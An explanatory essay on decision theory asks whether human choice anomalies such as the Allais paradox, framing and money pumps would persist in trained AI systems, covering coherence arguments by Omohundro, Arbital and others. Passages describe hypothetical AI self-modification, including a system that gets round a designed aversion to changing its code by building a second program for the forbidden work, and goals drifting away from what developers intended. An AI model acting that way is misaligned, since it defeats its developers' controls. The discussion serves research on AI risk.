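# Would the causes of human decision anomalies carry over to trained AI systems?

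## Human decision anomalies and their place in arguments about advanced AI

A decision anomaly is a systematic pattern of choice that breaks the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a consistent agent chooses under uncertainty. For example, some patients tend to choose surgery when they read its survival rates and to decline it when they read the equivalent death rates. Economists and psychologists have collected such patterns since the 1950s. Proposed explanations include limited working memory, evolved rules of thumb, emotion and sensitivity to wording.

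Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that very capable systems will choose consistently. People are the obvious counterexample, since they can build rockets but still violate expected utility theory. A common reply is that these violations come from limits specific to humans, which more capable systems won't have. Whether that reply is right depends on what causes the anomalies in people, and on whether neural networks, which learn largely from human writing, have anything that has the same effect.

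### Expected utility theory

Take an agent (a person, a company, a program) that must choose between gambles, where each gamble leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theory attaches a number to each outcome, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. To value a gamble, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 90% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, has the expected utility

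0.9 × u($5 million) + 0.1 × u($0).

A consistent agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Utility need not be proportional to money, so an agent may care a great deal about its first million and hardly at all about its fifth.

Nobody has to suppose that the agent does this arithmetic. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full. Three of them matter here:

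- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it also likes a 10% chance of B at least as much as a 10% chance of A, provided the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.

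(The fourth, continuity, rules out outcomes so bad that no probability of them, however small, is worth risking. Nothing below turns on it.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences. His result is the basis for the broader notion of coherence, in which an agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit a single utility function and a single probability distribution. An agent can be coherent whatever it wants, even if it cares only about collecting pebbles.

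Not every violation of the expected utility axioms is a mistake. Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. They think a rational person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Independence has also had serious opponents since the 1950s.

The axioms also rely on an unstated requirement. They treat an option as a set of outcomes with their probabilities, so two descriptions of the same set count as one option. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this requirement invariance, meaning that the same problem should get the same choice however it is worded. They ranked it above the other requirements. Many theorists had given up independence, and some had given up transitivity, to fit what people do. People's choices also vary with the wording,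 but a theory that allowed this would have little claim to describe rational choice.

### Two ways to lose money

The simplest violation is a circular preference. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and mathematics, gives a version that goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco, it would rather be in San Jose, so it pays another $50. In San Jose, it would rather be in Berkeley, so it pays $50 to go back. It has spent $150 to end up where it started, and nothing stops it from repeating the trip.

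No utility function fits these preferences. The three rides would require u(San Francisco) > u(Berkeley), u(San Jose) > u(San Francisco) and u(Berkeley) > u(San Jose), which together imply u(Berkeley) > u(Berkeley). A money pump is a series of trades like this, where each trade is acceptable to the agent but the series is certain to leave it worse off.

It is not entirely clear how often people have circular preferences. In 1969 Tversky offered subjects five gambles, ranging in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4. He reported that a good number preferred each gamble to the next, which had a visibly smaller prize and almost the same odds, but preferred the last gamble to the first, which had clearly worse odds. Other researchers have replicated the result, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) notes a continuing controversy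 over how much evidence there is for intransitive preferences in general.

The second example concerns independence, and it takes more work. Arbital asks for two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million |

Most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 9% chance of $5 million in the second. Either answer is reasonable by itself. An agent that takes the certain $1 million might benefit little from another $4 million.

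Together they are inconsistent. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first answer means

u(1) > 0.9 u(5) + 0.1 u(0).

The second answer means

0.09 u(5) + 0.91 u(0) > 0.1 u(1) + 0.9 u(0).

Subtract 0.9 u(0) from both sides of the second line and multiply by ten:

0.9 u(5) + 0.1 u(0) > u(1).

This is the first inequality reversed, so no assignment of utilities satisfies both, however much or little the agent cares about money. The choices violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of gambles is a 10% chance of playing the first pair.

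Arbital gives an example in which this inconsistency makes an agent lose a small amount of money. Two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99, and a switch determines which of the second pair of gambles the agent holds. At A, it wins $1 million on 90 to 99. At B, it wins $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, but the agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch. The die for the tens digit lands first. If it shows anything but 9, the agent wins nothing on either setting. If it shows 9, A now guarantees $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. These are the same options as in the first choice, where the agent prefers certainty, so it pays a second penny to move the switch back to A.

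An agent that never touched the switch would have won the same prize on every possible roll. The switching agent loses one penny nine times in ten and two pennies otherwise. The loss depends on some short-sightedness, since an agent that foresaw its own change of mind could see that the first penny buys nothing.

### How solid the Allais evidence is

The French economist Maurice Allais published two problems of this kind in 1953. In the famous one, the Allais paradox proper, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Arbital's version is an example of the other, the common-ratio effect, in which the second pair comes from dividing every chance of winning in the first pair by the same number.

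These effects are less universal than textbooks tend to suggest. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) re-examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. The effect appeared in 59.4% of the designs, was absent in 30.1%, and was reversed in 10.5%. It was more likely when the prizes were large and hypothetical or when the middle prize was close in size to the top one, and less likely when the gambles were described as frequencies or multi-stage lotteries. In an earlier count, they found the standard pattern for the Allais paradox itself in under half of 81 designs. An AI system that answers one such pair consistently has therefore not been shown to be more coherent than people, since many human samples would pass the same test.

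The effect may also be only noise. Suppose that people maximize expected utility but sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often when two options are close in value. Dividing all the probabilities by ten also divides the difference in expected utility by ten, so people make more mistakes in the second choice. Someone who consistently prefers the safe option will then choose the safe option in the first pair and the risky one in the scaled-down pair more often than the reverse, and the experimenter will record an anomaly even though the person's preference never changed.

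Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues grant in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* that this could explain the older data. They had 115 students in Zurich make each choice eleven times, for real money, and recorded how long each answer took. People answer faster when they clearly prefer one option, so the researchers could often use the choices and response times to infer a preference that would hold under a wide range of assumptions about noise. Among students whose preferences the method revealed, between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option in the scaled-down common-ratio pairs, but only 9% to 14% did when the alternative was certain. The same method also confirmed the Allais paradox proper in two of three problems.

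For what follows, it seems about right to me to treat the anomaly as real but heavily dependent on presentation, and a single answer from a person as weak evidence of it. A single answer from a language model is also weak evidence, because the model's answers can differ from one run to the next.

### Framing, loss aversion and anchoring

A framing effect is a change in preference caused only by a change in how the options are described. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman report, one group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same figures as deaths. Radiation was favoured by 18% of the first group and 44% of the second, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible to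 the effect than clinic patients.

Framing can also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Choosing the risky gain and the sure loss instead gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the experimenters presented the options already combined, people always chose the better one.

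Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and it is why many people refuse a fair bet on a coin toss. Researchers measure it with a coefficient, lambda. A lambda of 1 means no loss aversion, and a lambda of 2 means that a loss of $50 weighs as much as a gain of $100. Loss aversion conflicts with expected utility theory, as usually applied to final wealth, because people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and describing the same final outcomes differently can move that point.

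Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward an earlier number, even when that number is clearly irrelevant. People who have just seen a high random number tend to guess a higher price for a bottle of wine.

### The proposed causes

Limited working memory is the most straightforward of the four explanations that recur in this debate. A person can hold only a few items in mind at once, and so fails to combine two decisions or compare every feature of two gambles. Evolved heuristics are quick rules that worked well enough in the environments where human ancestors lived but fail on artificial problems with exact probabilities. Emotion could affect choices through fear of a loss, or through the regret people expect to feel if they give up a guaranteed million and win nothing.

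Sensitivity to wording is an odd entry on the list of causes because it only restates the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman propose that this happens because people do not automatically convert a decision into a standard form before judging it. People do make this kind of correction when they look at objects, so a white plate seen at an angle in dim light still looks round and white. If they are right, the cause is a missing processing step, and researchers can at least ask whether a neural network has that step.

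### The dispute about capable AI

The argument that capable AI will be coherent starts from losses like the $150 and the two pennies. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by a critic of the argument, sets it out in three steps. First, certain theorems imply that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some available alternative beats. Second, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Third, these agents will therefore be representable as maximizing expected utility.

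The second step needs a process that removes the losses. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists three ways this could happen: the agent reforms its own preferences, the process that creates the agent favours coherent agents, or coherent agents have an advantage over others. All three are forms of optimization pressure, meaning any training, selection, redesign or self-modification that removes behaviour because it scores worse.

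Arbital argues that no agent with limited computation can be perfectly coherent, but it expects that humans will be unable to predict any large violation in advance. A violation simple enough for us to foresee would also take little enough computation for the agent to remove. The agent might still, for example, assign a probability of 30% to a mathematical claim, then 60% to the claim together with a certain lemma, because the lemma suggests a proof. Those answers are incoherent because two statements can never be more probable together than one of them alone.

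Incoherent preferences could matter for risk because an agent that works towards a goal one day and against it the next wastes much of its effort. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) suggests that as agents with preferences become more coherent, they will generally pursue their goals more forcefully. But it leaves open how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and says it may often be too weak to matter.

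People are the most capable agents that evolution has produced, and they still choose inconsistently despite having had every opportunity to notice their losses. According to the human-limits reply, this inconsistency comes from limits particular to humans. A comment on the essay *Contra strong coherence*, for example, treats human biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment and computers as hardware that can run more coherent agents. Even if the reply is right about people, it leaves open whether an agent without those limits would be coherent.

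### How developers train these systems

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next.

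Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) that people judge a model's answers for correctness and coherent reasoning, while pretraining rewards likely continuations. That reward does not depend on whether the choices described in the text are consistent. If the text describes an ordinary person facing Allais's problem, a good predictor should predict the usual inconsistent answers.

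Later stages of training change the model's behaviour in other ways. In instruction tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the document. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grades may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it calculate an expected value or recognise that two questions are the same.

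Reinforcement learning is a kind of optimization pressure, but it acts only on behaviour that affects the score. Arbital allows that a training process strong enough to produce a very capable agent might still fail to remove a particular incoherence, which could then persist as long as the agent's own self-correction didn't remove it either.

### What "carry over" could mean

Suppose a trained model takes the certain million and then the 9% chance of five. At least four different things could be going on.

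A decision anomaly in a trained AI system could have the same cause as it does in a person. This is hard to imagine for some causes. If emotion requires a body with hormones and a heartbeat, for example, emotion could not cause an anomaly in a language model, which has no such body.

A trained AI system could have an analogous cause, meaning a feature that plays the same role in producing the anomaly as the human cause does, whatever it is made of. For example, a model that makes poor use of the middle of a long prompt might lose track of one gamble while it evaluates another, much as a person with an overloaded memory does.

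A model that shows a human decision anomaly could be imitating an answer that appears in its training data or that the prompt calls for, without anything resembling the human cause. If so, different training text, or an instruction to answer like a statistician, might be enough to remove the anomaly.

The inconsistency could also be new and only resemble a human one. For example, a model's preference might flip because the software splits "$1,000,000" and "$1 million" into different tokens. An experimenter would record a framing effect, but nothing in human psychology would explain it.

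The strength of the human-limits reply depends on what causes the anomaly. If an AI system has a memory limit like ours, extra computation might relieve it. Extra computation might have no effect on anomalies learned by imitating people, and better prediction of human text could even make the imitation closer unless later training counteracted it. The reply does not apply to anomalies peculiar to neural networks, because human limits do not cause them.

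### Three questions for each cause

Researchers first need to show that a proposed cause produces the anomaly in people. People have small working memories and also make inconsistent choices, but this does not show that the first causes the second. Better evidence would come from an experiment that burdens memory, for example by making subjects remember a string of digits, and finds that their choices become less consistent. Without such evidence, the absence of the proposed cause in a machine predicts very little about how the machine will choose.

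The next question is whether a trained network has an analogue of the cause. The analogue must play the same causal role, so a surface likeness is not enough. A model's context window, the text it can take in at once, may hold hundreds of pages, yet the model may still be unable to combine two gambles correctly.

The remaining question is whether changing a model's analogue of a human cause also changes the anomaly. A model could have a weak effective memory and also copy human answers to Allais's problem, with no connection between the two. It would then still choose the certain million if its memory improved.

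## The case that capable systems will shed human limits

The human-limits reply rests on differences between people and machines. Evolution built the brain for particular problems, and people have few ways to repair it. An artificial system would have a different origin and run on different hardware, and it might be much easier to correct. If so, human decisions are a poor guide to how such a system will choose.

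### The argument in five premises

No single writer sets out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. People's decision anomalies come from things specific to humans: the biology of the brain, and an evolutionary history that corrected only the mistakes that mattered in ancestral environments.
2. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose, by its own standards, something it could have kept.
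3. At least one process will remove such violations from highly capable AI systems. It could be (a) the system's modification of itself, (b) optimization pressure from outside, such as training, or (c) deliberate design.
4. This process will not have the limits that have kept people inconsistent. It will reach even violations that have not yet caused a loss, and removing them will usually cost less than leaving them in place.
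5. Any violations that remain will be too small or too intricate for humans to predict.

The conclusion is that human anomalies give us no reason to expect a highly capable AI system to be predictably incoherent.

Premise 1 is needed only to answer an objection to premise 3. If the other four premises are true, a capable system will look coherent, whatever makes people inconsistent. But people lose money through their inconsistencies, sometimes notice, and stay inconsistent anyway, which suggests that the corrective processes in premise 3 are weak. Premise 1 answers this objection by explaining why those processes failed in people. If an opponent showed that the anomalies come from something machines share, people would again be evidence against premise 3, even if the rest of the argument were untouched.

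The argument needs premise 3 because premise 2 alone doesn't show that a system will change. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, grants that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, but points out that this doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximizer. Any one of the three processes in premise 3 would be enough to turn the possible loss into an actual change.

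### Self-modification

Omohundro's 2007 conference talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gives an early version of the self-modification argument. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was then working on software that could understand its own behaviour and improve it by changing itself.

In Omohundro's view, the classical theory didn't explain why an AI system that comes out of some complicated process would obey the axioms that von Neumann, Savage and their successors listed. He thought it more convincing to show that disobeying them has bad consequences for the system. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and energy, and he defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up these resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

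Inconsistent beliefs can make an agent vulnerable, as the taxi rider's circular preference does. Suppose an agent gives a horse a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the horse wins, and the same for a ticket that returns $1 if the horse loses. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at those prices takes in $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the horse does. According to Omohundro, an agent with no vulnerabilities of these kinds must behave like an expected utility maximizer.

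His best-known illustration is a bird that attacked its own reflection. When he was younger, a male bird saw itself in the shiny bumper of his family's car and took the reflection for a rival. The reflection didn't retreat, so the bird kept attacking for hours, and it came back every day for a month. It won no territory and produced no extra offspring. If these birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have outbred the males that fought them, and the habit would have disappeared. But there were no bumpers while the birds were evolving, so natural selection never had a chance to act on the habit.

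Omohundro thought much the same was true of people. He argued that evolution makes animals rational in the situations that actually occur, but can leave them irrational in all sorts of ways elsewhere. He even claimed that the human irrationalities in the research literature always show up in situations that were uncommon during our evolution. This is a very strong form of premise 1, and his only evidence for it in the talk is the bird. The claim fits Allais's problem, which involves exact percentages and millions of dollars. Loss aversion seems harder to explain this way, since human ancestors must have faced gains and losses constantly.

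Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk given the year before, compares self-improvement with two other forces that push agents towards consistency. In a market, a trader can profit by finding another trader's irrationality and betting against it. In nature, a competing species can exploit an animal's irrational behaviour, and natural selection then tends to remove that behaviour. Both forces act only on flaws that a competitor is already exploiting. A self-improving system could look ahead by examining its own design and considering flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro said it would have an incentive to remove every flaw, provided this did not take too many resources.

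A correction has a one-time cost but prevents a loss every time the situation comes up. The agent that pays to move the Allais switch back and forth loses 1.1 cents on average each time. If it expects to meet the switch a thousand times, it should be willing to spend up to $11 on a correction, and if it expects never to meet it, nothing. Natural selection in effect makes the same trade-off, but based only on past encounters, and a bird's ancestors had met no bumpers. A self-improving system can count the encounters it expects, so how consistent it becomes will depend on how well it forecasts and how much corrections cost.

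Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, extended the argument to advanced AI systems of any design. He argued that systems that pursue goals will have a drive to model their own workings and improve them, where a drive is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Self-improving systems will then be driven to write down their goals as a utility function and to act approximately as an expected utility maximizer would. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described every irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement. He compared rational systems to an attracting surface in the space of possible designs, because self-improving systems can start almost anywhere in that space and still move towards the surface as they change themselves.

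People try to improve themselves too. Omohundro put the human self-improvement industry at $8 billion in 2008, but few people have become expected utility maximizers. Defenders of the reply can answer that people have very poor access to their own machinery. Kaura's essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that people have some ability to choose between ways of thinking, but that it is limited, inflexible and doesn't reach involuntary processes. For example, if a good memory gets in the way of creative thinking, a person can't temporarily weaken it. An artificial system might be able to switch parts of itself on and off to suit the task. This difference in access seems to be the best support for premise 4, because it explains why people can understand a mistake and still keep making it.

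A system with access to its own code would still have to choose what to change. Reversing any one of the taxi rider's three preferences breaks the circle, but each reversal gives the rider a different favourite city, and consistency alone is no reason to choose one reversal over another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, worry about this kind of choice. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to people's formative experiences, which can depend on a thought happening to occur on one day rather than another. Small twists in a self-modifying AI's early thinking could let one idiosyncratic preference prevail over all the others. Even if developers instilled the beginnings of curiosity or kindness, Yudkowsky and Soares think the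 system would be more likely to remove them than to strengthen them. So an AI system might shed its inconsistencies and end up with goals that nobody intended.

Self-modification is also risky, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals could make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concluded that a system able to modify itself would study itself in detail before making any changes. That caution might also give it a reason to leave alone an inconsistency that does little harm.

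Omohundro's argument directly addresses only one of the four proposed human causes, evolved heuristics, which he treats as part of a broader category of behaviour that evolution never had occasion to correct. In the 2007 talk he discusses which experiences are worth storing in memory, but not how many items a mind can hold at once. The closest he comes to emotion is a thought experiment in the 2008 talk, in which designers try to prevent self-modification by making a system feel nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its code. He expected the system to treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work. If he is right, an emotion-like aversion wouldn't stop a system from correcting an anomaly for long. He does not discuss sensitivity to wording.

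### Pressure from outside

The Arbital article assumes much less about the agent. It argues that optimization can make a system look coherent even if nobody involved knows about expected utility theory.

If a training procedure scores agents partly on the money they have left, the taxi rider's circular trips will lower its score, and training will make them rarer. If developers build twenty agents and keep the best, they will probably not keep one that spends its budget on circular trips. A programmer who sees the taxi bills will treat them as a bug. The agent itself, if it cares about money at all, may notice that it has spent $150 and is back in Berkeley. In each case the behaviour disappears because it is wasteful, and no one has to classify it as irrational. Arbital claims that if this happens to enough kinds of waste, the agents that remain will look like expected utility maximizers.

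The argument holds only if the pressure is strong and applies to many kinds of waste. There must also be a better alternative that the agent can find with a reasonable amount of computation.

This last condition rules out perfect coherence. A perfectly coherent agent would have to assign probability 1 to every mathematical theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet, because a theorem can't turn out to be false. No finite computer can do that. The Arbital article calls it quite plausible that advanced agents will instead conform to some bounded version of rationality that fits inside a real computer, but nobody has said exactly what that version is. So the article rests its practical conclusions on a weaker claim about human observers, which is premise 5.

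If a strong optimizer has already removed every mistake a human could foresee, a human observer is like a club chess player watching a grandmaster. The club player can be confident that the grandmaster will sometimes blunder, but can't predict on which move.

This claim could be true of an agent that is still incoherent in many ways. It is also hard to test. A researcher might find a framing effect in a current model by trying thousands of rewordings, but a defender of the claim can reply that nobody predicted that particular effect, or that the model isn't yet optimized enough for the argument to apply.

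Omohundro used the example of a bird attacking a shiny bumper to fault natural selection for correcting only the situations that arise. Training has the same weakness, since it scores only the behaviour that turns up in training. An agent that never met the equivalent of a shiny bumper there could still attack one after its release. Unlike natural selection, developers can invent situations in advance, and they could give an agent a million artificial Allais problems if they thought it worth the expense. But removing the anomalies would then depend heavily on the developers' foresight, and Arbital's requirement that the pressure be general rests on the assumption that the gaps in training will not be too large.

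For beliefs, as opposed to preferences, the pressure can be quite precise. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, explains that developers train models to predict by rewarding them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Suppose that it rains on 70% of days with a certain kind of sky, and that a model always gives such days a probability p of rain. Its average score is

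0.7 × log(p) + 0.3 × log(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the honest forecast of 70% scores about −0.61 on average, and an overconfident 90% scores about −0.76. Every other forecast also scores worse than 70%, so the model needs no separate instruction to be well calibrated.

The supplement treats this as theory known long before ChatGPT. It is a good example of optimization pressure producing one part of coherence as a by-product. That part doesn't automatically extend to choices, since a model could forecast rain perfectly and still take the certain million and then the 9% chance of five million.

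Some proponents expect pressure of this kind to act on goals as well. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Gillen discusses two kinds of capable system. One pursues a fixed goal in every context. The other can pursue goals, but which goal it pursues, if any, depends on the context. Gillen thinks the second kind is unstable, because there is at least some pressure towards a fixed goal both during training and while the system is in use. He therefore thinks a fixed goal is very likely in the end, though he is less sure when. A system whose goals change with the context need not make circular trades, but it could easily undo its own earlier work, which is the sort of waste that Arbital expects optimization to remove.

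Arbital does not single out any of the four human causes. It attributes people's preference reversals to a shifting balance of drives and desires that their surroundings can strengthen or weaken. That is close to emotion, though the article doesn't use the word. It also says that experimenters can produce circular preferences more easily when they hide the circle among other questions. This might point to limited working memory, but the article doesn't make that connection. The omission matters less than it would in Omohundro's argument, because training that penalizes a loss does so whether the loss came from a memory lapse, a crude rule of thumb, fear or a change of wording. Such training will do little about an anomaly that causes no loss.

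### Design

A developer could also try to build a coherent system from the start. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception takes two missiles that cost $50,000 each. Many incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and are so inaccurate that they will land in a field. The weapon control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the expected cost of shooting it down.

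Suppose, using invented figures, that a rocket has probability q of hitting a building and would do $10 million of harm if it did, and that firing an interceptor costs $100,000 and works nine times in ten. Firing prevents 0.9 × q × $10 million of harm on average, which exceeds its cost when q is above about 1.1%. A controller with a human-style framing effect might fire when its display showed the chance of a hit but hold back when it showed the equivalent chance of a miss. No designer would accept that with lives at stake. Omohundro concludes that for important tasks, designers will have strong reasons to build self-consistent systems, and therefore systems that maximize an expected utility.

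Unlike the other two arguments, this one can apply to a system that never made the mistakes in the first place. For example, a program that chooses by calculating expected utilities from a fixed table of outcomes and probabilities has no framing effect, as long as different descriptions of the same situation lead to the same table.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), list improved rationality among the advantages that AI could have over people, and say that machines "could be written to be vastly more rational than humans". The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describe the aim of AI research as building a synthetic homo economicus, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They suggest that economists' idealized assumptions may fit machines better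 than they have ever fitted people. These claims are about what programmers could write and what researchers are trying to build, and they don't show that a system whose behaviour comes mostly from training will be that rational.

Even a designer who writes every line runs into the cost of computation. Omohundro gives the number of steps that a straightforward calculation of the best action would take, which grows in proportion to

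N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ,

where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible sensor readings at each step and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each, this comes to about 10²¹ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to choose its first action.

Real systems have limited resources, so they can only approximate full rationality. Omohundro calls a system "rationally shaped" if it makes the best approximation its resources allow. With very little computation, the best design simply responds to whatever it senses. As resources grow, the best designs add learning, then memory of particular events, then deliberation, then reasoning about their own reasoning, and then self-improvement. Full rationality comes at the end of this series. A system partway along would have some inconsistencies, but they would come from its limited resources,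 and there is no obvious reason for them to resemble human ones.

Kaura's essay disputes Kevin Kelly's argument in *Wired* that no mind can be good at everything, which Erik Hoel extended on his blog. Kelly and Hoel think that improving one mental ability tends to impair another, so a machine that is far better than people at everything may be impossible. Kaura accepts that there are trade-offs but thinks the ones we know about belong to organic brains. A larger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons could sit closer together and communicate faster, but human cortical neurons are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. Computers aren't bound by these limits. They will have trade-offs of their own, but Kaura expects those to constrain them only at a level far beyond ours.

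Most of the essay is about ability, and an agent can be very able without being coherent. Its discussion of why human thinking evolved is more relevant to decision anomalies. Evolution selected people for having descendants in a group of other people, where being likeable can help more than being right. Kaura argues that this left people with social biases and quick, coarse rules of thumb, which they overcome only with formal methods, computers and a lot of effort. A system built on formal principles from the bottom up might use the accurate methods directly. Kaura admits that this argument is abstract and that it isn't clear how rigidly formal the most effective system would be.

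Kaura thus names only one of the four causes, evolved heuristics. The discussion of brain size and neurons might bear on working memory, but Kaura never makes that link and does not discuss emotion or wording as causes of inconsistent choice. In the missile defence example, Omohundro says only that people sometimes behave irrationally and does not explain why.

Kaura also gives a reason for human inconsistency that isn't on the list, which is that people don't really have strong and stable final goals. They drift, neglect things they say they care about, and try to keep their incompatible goals from clashing badly enough to notice. Kaura thinks a deliberately designed system will probably not be like this. One reader of the essay asked whether the most important trade-off might be between effective intelligence and fixed, consistent goals. Kaura replied that wavering motivation could well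 have evolved together with human intelligence, since an animal whose goals keep shifting has to keep revising its plans, which takes a lot of thought. But that would be a fact about the route evolution took, and other routes to intelligence might not need inconsistent goals.

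## The case that anomalies will persist in trained systems

Researchers who expect trained systems to go on choosing inconsistently give at least four reasons. The systems learn from inconsistent people, no computer has the resources to work out the best choice every time, large systems may be too complicated to serve a single goal, and neural networks have their own sources of inconsistency. These reasons lead to different forecasts, and evidence for one can count against another.

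### Learning from inconsistent people

The inheritance argument starts from pretraining. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a language model's main objective is to predict words, so it tends to reproduce the patterns of word use that recur most often in its data.

The logarithmic score that pushes a weather model towards a calibrated 70% forecast also pushes a language model to match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the people in that text take the certain $1 million in the first of Allais's choices, and 65% take the 9% chance of $5 million in the second. The model scores best when it gives those answers probabilities of 80% and 65%. Moving its predictions towards a consistent pair of answers would lower its score. Pretraining therefore puts anomalies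 into the model through the kind of pressure that, according to Arbital, should remove them.

The people in the data need not even be inconsistent themselves. Imagine three equal groups of people with these preferences, best city first:

- San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose
- San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley
- Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco

Two thirds of the people a model learns from might prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, while two thirds prefer San Jose to San Francisco and two thirds prefer Berkeley to San Jose. A model that always gave the most common answer would then have circular preferences like the taxi rider's, even though each person it learned from had consistent ones. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

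The argument covers only systems that learn from human data. In their survey of rationality in AI, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi contrast such systems with programs that follow explicit logical rules. Those programs can be biased too, but the bias comes from whoever wrote the rules. The argument also doesn't cover a program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself, since it has no human choices to copy.

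If an anomaly comes from the data, though, different data should remove it. A suitable prompt might too, since a good predictor of human writing also has to predict what economists and statisticians write. Later training doesn't always help. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) cites experiments in which instruction tuning and human feedback made some biases stronger.

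On this view, greater capability alone will not remove the anomalies, because better predictors will copy people more faithfully until developers train them towards something else. The anomalies will probably disappear first where automatic checks set the score, as in programming, and last where human approval sets it.

### The cost of working out the best choice

In *Humans*, a talk published by the website Edge, the psychologist Tom Griffiths objects to judging people by expected utility theory, which requires an agent to take the best action however hard it is to find. Griffiths argues that no realistic organism or computer can meet this standard, because all of them have limited computation. If he is right, the human-limits reply is wrong to treat this limit as specific to people.

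Griffiths proposes another standard, resource rationality, which says an agent should use whatever procedure best balances the expected utility of its actions against the computation required. This is close to what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls bounded optimality, where an agent does at least as well as any other agent with the same computational resources. An agent could be perfectly resource-rational and still have biases.

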